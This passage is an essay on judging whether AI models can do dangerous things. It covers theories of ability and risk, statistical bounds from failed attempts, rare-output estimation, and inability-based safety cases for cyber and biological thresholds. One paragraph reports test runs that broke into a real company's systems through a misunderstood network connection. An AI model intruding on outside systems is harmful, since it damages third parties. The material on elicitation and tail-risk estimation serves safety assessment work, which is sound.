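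Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries a task, not how likely it is to succeed when it tries. They acknowledge that a model that never failed to refuse would raise Lehrer's problem again, because it would seem odd to say that the model was still able to do the task. They could adopt Mandelkern's amendment and measure how available an action is to a model by the probability of outputs that would carry it out. Since a language model gives every output some probability, its abilities would then fade gradually as refusal improved, with no clear point at which they disappeared.

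### What can still happen from this moment

Ability belongs to a person or a model, while logicians who study branching time ask what is possible at a given moment. Arthur Prior, Richmond Thomason and Nuel Belnap developed models in which each moment has a single past and a branching future. Each complete path through the resulting tree is called a history. An event is really possible at a moment m if it occurs at m or later in at least one history that passes through m.

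As time passes, events permanently rule out some histories. If m′ is later than m on the same path, every history in H(m′) is also in H(m). For example, you may still be able to catch the nine o'clock train at 8.55, but at 9.01 you cannot, even if you missed it by a second.

A skill that a Pythia model acquires in training was possible from the start, since training did lead to it. Training changes how soon the model can acquire the skill, so a checkpoint saved just before it appears is much better placed than an early one, which can look like a possibility opening. "The model acquires the skill within 1,000 steps" may be impossible at step 20,000 and possible at step 90,000. A possibility without a deadline can only close, but one with a deadline counted from the current step can open as training continues. An assessor who says that a model "cannot yet" do something is usually making a claim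 with this kind of moving deadline.

Developers also keep possibilities open by saving checkpoints. Someone who has trained a model in one direction for months can load an earlier checkpoint and train it in another. If the developer deletes every copy, this is no longer possible, although a new training run might still produce a similar model. Once the weights are public, nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

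How many futures are open also depends on how much of the present we hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two proposals. Peter van Inwagen holds fixed the past and the laws of nature, so a person can do whatever is compatible with both. Christian List holds fixed only the facts at the level of agents and their choices, not every physical detail.

Suppose that 3 in 10 training runs of a recipe produce a model with some skill, and that the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly when given the same random seed. Once the developer has set the seed, the computer's complete physical state allows only one outcome, provided that nobody interferes. By van Inwagen's standard, the skill is then either certain or impossible for that run. If we hold only the recipe fixed, both outcomes remain possible. Assessors nearly always need this second standard, because they do not know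 which seeds lead to the skill and the developer can run the recipe again.

### The potential to acquire a potential

An adult who has never touched a violin cannot play one, and neither can a table, but the adult could learn. Barbara Vetter would say that the adult has a potentiality to acquire the ability to play, and therefore an iterated potentiality to play. Similarly, a glass has a potentiality to break, and the sand it was made from had a potentiality to become something that can break. For Vetter, potentialities belong to things themselves and are more basic than facts about what happens in other possible worlds.

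A base model that fails at a task, but would succeed after one short fine-tuning run, is like the adult. A safety assessment limited to what the model can do now would class it with the table. In judging how serious this is, the cost and difficulty of each stage matter more than the number of iterations, because even a network with random weights has an iterated potentiality for anything that some training could teach it. The computer that could store the network has one too.

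Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a different model, because they think fine-tuning differs from other training only in degree. On their account, the base model in this example lacks the ability, even if an afternoon of fine-tuning would produce it. But they also say that if very little computation is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability and fine-tuning only brought it out. They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning required could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

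Vetter's view and theirs differ on what the base model has, but they need not lead to different safety decisions. A model does not normally fine-tune itself, so someone else has to realise its potential. If a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, only the company and anyone who steals the weights have the opportunity to do this. If the company publishes the weights, the model's potential is unchanged, but many more people have the opportunity to realise it. An assessment before publication therefore has to cover what the model could do after other people fine-tune it.

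(Vetter's theory does not solve every problem about ability. Her potentialities follow the ordinary logic of possibility, so anyone who hits the bullseye had the potential to hit it. She needs a separate explanation of why Kenny's darts player still seems to lack the ability.)

### Two bombs with the same odds

These ideas concern what could happen, and they don't directly settle how worried to be about it. On the usual view, the more probable a harm is given the evidence, the higher the risk. Duncan Pritchard thinks this misses something. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, retell his argument, in which a scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area. In one case, it explodes only if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. In the other, it explodes only if the worst horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the weakest football team left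 in the FA Cup beats the strongest by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a full sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of an explosion are 14 million to one in both cases.

He judges the lottery bomb to be far riskier because it would go off if a few balls fell slightly differently, whereas the other bomb would go off only in a world very unlike ours. On his modal account, the less the actual world would have to change for an event to occur, the closer the possibility and the higher the risk.

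Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people. Participants tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the risks to be equal, as the probabilistic account predicts. The preference also has other explanations, since people find a lottery draw easier to imagine and may not believe the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to one for a ten-goal win similar to the one in the example. If all three events had those odds and were independent, the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 125 billion, and the second bomb would be much less risky on any account.

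Ebert and colleagues also introduce a third, normic account of risk, which measures how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, given the evidence. A particular result in a fair lottery needs no such explanation, but if a car's brakes fail the day after a service, there has to be one, such as a faulty part or a careless mechanic. The brake failure would therefore have a low normic risk, even if it were more probable than a particular lottery result.

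### One seed or six decisions

Two imaginary training projects show how the accounts differ when applied to AI. Each project has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous capability.

In the first project, a program draws one of a million random seeds, and exactly one of them leads to the capability. In the second, the seed makes no difference, but the capability appears only if six independent decisions about data, rewards and tools all go a certain way. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of going that way, so the chance that all six do is one in a million.

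| Account of risk | One particular seed | Six decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | One in a million. | One in a million, so the risk is the same. |
| Modal | High, because only one number would have to be different. | Low, because six things would have to be different. |
| Normic | High, because no seed needs more explanation than another. | Low if each decision would mean that someone had broken a rule. Higher if each could routinely have gone either way. |

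The normic verdict on the six decisions is the least settled. If all six went the dangerous way, many people would suspect a common cause, such as pressure to release a stronger model. But if the decisions were independent and routine, the outcome would need no explanation beyond bad luck, as with a lottery.

The modal account captures a real difference between the projects, but not always the one that matters, because Pritchard's closeness measures how little would have to be different rather than how easily a particular person could make it different. Someone who wants the capability and knows both the seed and the six decisions can make either project succeed in one run. If they know the six decisions but not the seed, the second project still takes one run, while the first may take hundreds of thousands. The "distant" capability is then much easier to produce on purpose.

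The six-decision estimate is also more sensitive to errors in its assumptions, like the estimate for the bacteria that needed five mutations at once. If the chance of each decision is really 1 in 5, the combined chance is 64 times as high, and it could be higher still if the decisions are not independent.

### Objections to closeness, and the replies

There is no agreed measure of closeness. Changing one digit of a random seed barely changes the training program but can alter nearly every weight in the finished network, so the two outcomes are close if we compare the programs but far apart if we compare the weights. Changing six decisions might require six meetings but leave most of the training data the same. One could also measure closeness by money, working days or the number of people who would have to agree, and each measure could rank the same possibilities differently.

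A defender of the modal account can reply that the measure should depend on the purpose of the assessment. Weber treats biological possibility this way, letting the relevant kind of accessibility depend on what a model is meant to explain. For an AI model with published weights, a sensible measure is what it would cost a competent outsider to produce the capability. For one on a company's own servers, it may be the number of separate safeguards that would have to fail. This makes closeness usable, but two assessors who agree on all the facts can now disagree about the risk because they have chosen different measures.

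Ignoring probability can also misdirect effort. If each of the six decisions has a 60% chance of going the dangerous way, the capability has a probability of about 4.7% but still requires six changes. A developer who ranked the two dangers by closeness would deal with the one-in-a-million seed first, although the other is more than 46,000 times as likely.

Pritchard accepts that probability is usually a good guide, because probable events tend to be close. He also thinks his account leads to better advice about safeguards. If a nuclear power station has one safety system, a single failure may lead to disaster, however rare such failures are. A second system that takes over when the first fails makes disaster more distant as well as less likely. The probabilistic account supports the same advice, since two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies will both fail only once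 in a million emergencies. But where nobody has reliable failure rates, an assessor can at least count how many things would have to go wrong.

A further objection concerns risks that depend on facts already settled. Ebert and colleagues mention someone in a 1970s house who is about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If the wall does contain asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be, even if every test has come back negative, because no possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. The same holds for a dangerous capability that a finished model has but no test has shown. To know the modal risk, an assessor would first have to know whether the model has the capability, which is what she is trying to find out.

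Pritchard replies that the actual level of risk differs from a person's best assessment of it, which can only use the information available, so the driller, or the assessor, should ask how much would have to change, relative to what she knows, for the bad outcome to occur. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) argues that the objection still stands, and raises the broader question of whether risk is objective or varies with a person's perspective. Pritchard's reply does seem to leave a gap, because an assessor who does not know whether the model has the capability does not know which world to measure distances from. To weigh the two possibilities against each other, she needs something like a probability.

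The modal and normic accounts also fit what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning, which is common but can be dangerous when there are many risks. People who reason this way conclude that the overall risk is low because each way something could go wrong has a low risk. Some regulators do something similar when they disregard every hazard below a fixed threshold. On the modal account, the risk that at least one of the possibilities on a list happens is the risk of the closest one, however long the list is. But probabilities add up. If a developer disregards 1,000 independent routes to a capability because each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to it, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them will.

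Ebert and colleagues reject the modal account but think there may be room for both the probabilistic and normic notions of risk. Other philosophers have proposed that risk depends on both closeness and the share of possible worlds in which the harm occurs. In AI assessments, it is hard to decide which danger to address first without estimating probabilities. Closeness is more useful for checking those estimates, because it draws attention to the particular change that would make an estimate wrong.

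Anthropic's incidents are an example. The six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed, but that rate is a poor measure of the models' ability, because most runs presumably involved no attempt on an outside system. Given what the testers believed about the environment, a break-in at a real company would have needed a special explanation, so its normic risk was low. Yet one misunderstanding about a network connection was enough to cause it. Anthropic says checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped reveal the problem sooner. With both measures in place, the same misunderstanding would probably have led to a stopped test.

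## Estimating the chance of a capability that tests have not shown

Deciding which of two dangers to address first requires estimating how probable each one is. For a capability that no test has shown, the main evidence is often just a count of failed attempts. This count puts a rough upper bound on the model's success rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

### How much a string of failures rules out

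If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 attempts the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the bound on its frequency is about 1 in 500.

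The table applies the formula to three budgets from the pass@k experiments.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Average successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 45,700 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 11,600 |
| 16,384 | 0.018% | 183 |

A model that fails 16,384 times in a row could still succeed in about 180 of every million uses. A tester would need about 3 million attempts without a success to lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million.

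The bound means that if p were any higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that p lies below the bound. To get a probability for p itself, we have to assume how likely each value was before the test. Under Laplace's rule of succession, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, and after n failures the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 16,384 failures, that is about 61 expected successes in a million uses, a third of the number at the upper bound.

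### A million outputs and one training run

The same formula works for training runs if n is the number of runs rather than the number of outputs. If a developer samples a million outputs from one model and none shows the capability, the bound on that model's success rate is about 3 in a million. But those outputs count as only one run without the capability, so the bound on the chance that repeating the training with a new random seed produces it is 95%.

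If nine training runs all lack the capability, the upper bound on the chance that a run produces it falls to 28%. Ten runs, the number *PolyPythias* had at each model size, lower the bound to 26%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights are a narrower sample. Nine fine-tuning runs from one base model put a bound on the chance that fine-tuning that model produces the capability, but they sample pretraining only once.

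Developers usually have evidence about a recipe beyond a single run, such as results from smaller models or earlier versions, so few of them would take 95% as their best estimate. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 3 after one failed run and 1 in 11 after nine. The gap between 33% and 95% shows that after a single run, the estimate depends mostly on what we assume beforehand.

### Attempts that share a prompt

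The formula also assumes independent attempts, so repeated attempts at one prompt bound the model's success rate only on that prompt. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 1% of the possible wordings of a task, and never on the rest. A tester who picks one wording at random and makes 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no success and reporting a bound of 0.03%. The average success rate over all wordings is 0.5%, about 17 times that bound. A tester who tried 10,000 random wordings once each would see about 50 successes.

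Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

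An automated judge scored these answers, and its errors may inflate the totals. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The experiment also mainly measures how often a model fails to refuse. Refusals are not failures at the task under Harding and Sharadin's account of ability, so a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to give them.

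New tools cause a more basic problem than correlated attempts do. If a model fails a task ten thousand times without a debugger, those failures put no numerical bound on its success rate with one, because none of the attempts used a debugger. The tester has to either argue that the debugger would make little difference or test again with it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Counting uses only whether each attempt succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same prompts by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much bigger set of prompts.

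The forecast relies on a regularity from the statistics of extremes. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest-scoring prompts. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −log Q by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 2, and the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8. The riskiest of 1,000 would then have about 10^−4, the riskiest of 10,000 about 1%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10%. A tester who stopped at 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would almost certainly have seen nothing.

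Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, most of the tests measured how likely the model was to produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

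The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 3,000. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning that a behaviour will probably appear at scale, but a low forecast gives little reassurance.

The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which their experiments do not cover. Testers also cannot use their shortcut of computing the probability of a fixed sentence for a network intrusion, because nobody can write down in advance the commands that would work. They would have to measure each elicitation probability by running the attack repeatedly, and if every run failed, they would have nothing to extrapolate from.

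### Importance sampling and internal activations

Another approach is to make the rare output common and correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often, take k samples x₁, …, x_k from the altered model, and compute

(1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability for the answer, and q is the altered model's. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally matched plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

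The method works well here because the models already knew how to answer and only had to be made more willing to. Making a model more willing to attack a network does not make it more skilled at doing so. If the altered model never succeeds either, every h is zero and so is the estimate. A tester could draw samples from a model that has the skill, but would need to have such a model already.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate an output's probability that might work even when nobody can find an example of it. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of transformers with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so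 just counting how often the token came up would almost always give zero.

One of Wu and Hilton's methods takes the vector of numbers just before the model's output layer for each of n random inputs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real vectors into n² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This gave better estimates than counting how often the random inputs themselves produced the token, but importance sampling, which uses gradients to search for inputs that produce it, did better still. They are still interested in the first method because a search can fail completely. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, no search would find an input with a given output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

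In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reported in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that both approaches have characteristic errors. For the rarest tokens, the searches often find no suitable input, so they give an estimate of zero. The method of recombining parts tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. They also pointed out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a safety tester would not have.

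Their alternative divides the rare event into stages. It keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the target token, generates new vectors near those, and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, even though each stage only requires measuring a 1-in-10 event. This method was more accurate than the recombining method in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as a safety assessor might, the recombining method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

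All these tests with internal vectors involved single tokens in tiny models. An intrusion takes thousands of tokens and depends on how other computers respond, so no single internal vector gives the chance of success. The method of multiplying the probabilities of each stage is easier to apply to such a task.

### Milestones in a long attack

McFadyen and colleagues describe how the 32 steps of AISI's simulated intrusion, The Last Ones, form nine milestones, which AISI uses to score progress. If a model got from each milestone to the next one time in four, it would complete the whole attack about once in 262,000 attempts (4^9). A tester who could save the state of the network at each milestone could instead make 100 attempts at each stage, 900 in total, and usually estimate the overall rate to within a factor of three.

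The estimate assumes that a model must pass every milestone to finish. In Zero Energy, the harder range, the misconfigured router let the models skip the outer machines, so a tester who had multiplied in the chance of breaking into those machines would have made the estimate too low. Conversely, a saved state can make the estimate too high if it contains a tidier set of stolen passwords and notes than the model would have gathered itself.

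Cost is the main reason to use milestones. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. The 299 failed attempts needed for a 1% bound would cost about $25,000, which a government institute could afford. A bound of one in a million would cost about $255 million.

### What 16 steps out of 32 could have told a forecaster

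Before Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on The Last Ones was Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 steps in AISI's tests and never finished in 10 attempts. By the zero-success formula, its completion rate could have been as high as 26%. A forecaster could try to improve on this estimate by using the step count.

The simplest model gives every step the same chance s and ends the attempt at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

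s + s² + … + s³².

This equals 16 when s is about 95.3%, which makes the chance of completing all 32 steps about 22%. If the steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6 should have finished about twice in 10 attempts. It would still fail all 10 about 9% of the time, so the result does not rule out equally hard steps, but it is some evidence that certain steps were much harder than others.

Very different results can produce an average of 16 completed steps. If every attempt stopped at the same difficult step, the completion rate could be close to zero, and more attempts would not help. If half the attempts finished and the other half failed at the first step, the average would also be 16. A forecaster would learn far more from how many attempts got past each step than from the average.

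Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished 3 times in 10. If every step is equally likely to succeed, an average of 22 corresponds to an s of about 97.6% and a predicted completion rate of 46%, and the observed 3 in 10 is consistent with that. The small rise in s from 95.3% to 97.6% doubles the predicted completion rate. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so much of the gain came from the three completed attempts.

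In March 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have said that a somewhat better model would sometimes finish, but could not have used the step count to predict when that model would arrive. The forecaster would have needed a trend across models for that, and AISI's trend estimates were changing quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above that trend.

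Even after the first success, a small number of attempts leaves the true success rate very uncertain. Three completions in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer checkpoint completed 6 in 10, but two checkpoints with the same true rate, and nine completions between them, would differ by at least three completions 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, and this is better evidence of improvement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10, and AISI later reported 3 in 10.

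The Decoder reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all the steps. These results were a poor guide to the next test, Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Applying the zero-success formula to failures instead of successes gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the conditions of that test.

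Partial scores might have given some warning, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so there was no ready-made list of steps to count. AISI's general forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress, even though it had been raising them throughout 2026, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported. AISI now describes the two Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Help Net Security adds that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could all raise the results.

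### Why a tiny probability is still not an impossibility

When no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is still above zero for any finite number of attempts. A rate of exactly zero is impossible for a language model's outputs, because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, but it is at least conceivable for training runs. There, one might try to get around the bound by treating "the rate is exactly zero" as a hypothesis that failures can confirm.

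Suppose we give a 50% chance beforehand that a process's success rate is zero, and the only alternative is a rate of 1 in 100. After 16,384 failed runs, far more than anyone could afford, we would be almost certain that the rate is zero. If the alternative is a rate of 1 in a million, the same failures raise the probability of zero only from 50% to 50.4%, because a process with that rate would have a 98% chance of failing every run too. Failures can rule out larger rates, but they can hardly distinguish zero from a rate much smaller than 1 divided by the number of runs.

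These estimates apply to one training process, so more data about it cannot rule out the capability under other processes that the fixed conditions allow. Even a probability of exactly zero would not rule it out. For example, if a developer sets the learning rate to zero, training never changes the weights, so that process cannot produce any new capability. Another process with the same architecture, data and budget but an ordinary learning rate might produce the capability in question every time.

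## How safety assessments argue that a model cannot do something

Developers have to decide whether a model that failed tests for dangerous capabilities is safe to release. One method is to make a safety case, a practice that comes from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a safety case for AI could use, and compares them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be unwilling to steal even if able to (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

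An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every safeguard, while a control argument relies on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Approved organisations can use it as Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If Mythos can do something dangerous, an argument that Fable is safe has to rely on Fable's safeguards.

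*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and have to replace them as models crossed dangerous thresholds. This has largely happened for cyberattacks. Developers still use inability arguments for thresholds they think their models have not crossed, such as the ability to help create new biological weapons.

### The steps of an inability argument

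Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure for inability arguments, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version for cyberattacks. The table shows the main steps and how each relates to the five possible meanings of "could not".

| Step | What the developer has to show | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Who could do what damage with the model's help. | No claim yet. It defines the capability X. |
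| Choose stand-in tasks | A model that fails these tasks could not cause the harm. | No claim by itself. It makes failure on the tasks count as evidence about X. |
| Elicit the capability | The testers tried as hard as a plausible attacker would. | It counts against the possibility that the model has X but the tests did not show it. |
| Find failure | The model still fails. | This training run did not find X. |
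| Add a margin | Likely improvements would still leave the model short of success. | The expected kinds of further training are unlikely to produce X. |

An inability argument concerns one finished model and the changes that people are likely to make to it. None of its steps supports either of the two strongest claims, that no weights compute X or that no feasible training finds such weights.

Goemans and colleagues define a harm by its attacker, method and target. In one of their examples, a technical non-expert uses a model to find flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill level up. They start with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This assumes that tasks are difficult for models in roughly the same order as for people, which isn't always true. Claude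 Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step intrusion, but its first attempts at Cooling Tower got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

The method Goemans and colleagues propose also works only for attacks that somebody can describe in advance. For new kinds of attack, they suggest that developers monitor how people use the model after release and revise the safety case if something new appears. This may be the best available option, but a plan for noticing a capability gives no evidence that the model lacks it.

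Testing some harms directly would be dangerous, so testers use proxy tasks instead. Failure on a proxy proves little unless any model that can do the harmful task can also do the proxy. Clymer and colleagues give the example of setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, as a proxy for surviving and making a profit on the internet. A model might fail at this and still earn money in some other way. Goemans and colleagues therefore require a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the proxies are representative. They also want developers to list "defeaters", the known ways in which the argument could fail.

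Clymer and colleagues recommend that a red team, which plays the attacker, carry out the proxy tasks and fine-tune the model on these demonstrations to bring out hidden capabilities. They consider failure after such training stronger evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning, which only strengthens behaviour that the model already tries. Even fine-tuning can miss a capability, for example if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or if the model would succeed by a different strategy.

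The two papers differ on how to express the result. Clymer and colleagues want an estimate that the probability of catastrophe is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, for a stated period of use. Goemans and colleagues state their threshold in words because they think nobody can yet calculate such a risk reliably. They seem right about the calculation, since a model's repeated failures at a task only put an upper bound on its success rate, and the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and who is defending. But people can easily disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold stated in words.

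The last step is to measure the margin of safety, which Clymer and colleagues propose doing with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can do only the easiest version has a large margin. Such margins can disappear quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected this trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical.

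### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. This means that an inability argument had failed, which is a weaker claim than saying that Astra has the capability. OpenAI based its conclusion on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments, but gave no scores in the announcement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

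Anthropic had reasoned similarly a year earlier. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards. Under this policy, uncertainty leads to more caution, so a finding of "cannot rule out" may be due to the state of the tests as much as to the model.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra meets the Critical threshold. It is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because testers can have the model demonstrate it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine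 that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The definition of Critical goes further, requiring success against "many" critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI describes only a few targets, and the wording of its verdict, "without a person guiding each step", would allow some human help. It is therefore a matter of judgement whether these successes meet the full definition, though it is hard to fault OpenAI for erring on this side. The verdict is also conditional on "the right tools and access", a condition OpenAI's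 *Safety overview* (2026) repeated when the model came out two days later. A claim that a model lacks a capability should specify the tools and access just as clearly.

### One threshold crossed and the next one not

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could functionally replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

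To "treat" a model as having a capability is a precaution and doesn't require proof. Anthropic uses the same wording for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. For CB-2, however, Anthropic does argue that Opus 5.5 lacks the capability, mainly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

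When an assessment judges a model by comparing it with an earlier one, its conclusion can't be more certain than the conclusion about the earlier model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, it had called the same judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Comparisons can also hide gradual change. If each new model does 7% better than the last, every step looks modest, but performance doubles after about ten models.

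For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes some of the evidence. Teams used the model on demanding scientific projects, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or cited research of little relevance. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but objects that Anthropic did not state what result would have changed it. The objection is fair, because readers otherwise can't tell how close the model came. The model's weaknesses may also matter less to a team with good judgement, which could reject the worse ideas.

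The meaning of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets it only if it could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Under the new wording, a model can be very useful to a capable team and still not meet the threshold. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

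Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, and cites outside tests whose findings are consistent with this. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. METR states that it did not intend this work to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. Its findings therefore give Anthropic's conclusion some support, but METR did not confirm it.

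Anthropic also makes weaker claims. It sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, which is reassuring only to the extent that its testers looked hard for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale. Saying "unlikely" is easier to defend than saying "cannot" because it allows for the possibility that the capability exists.

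### The elicitation gap

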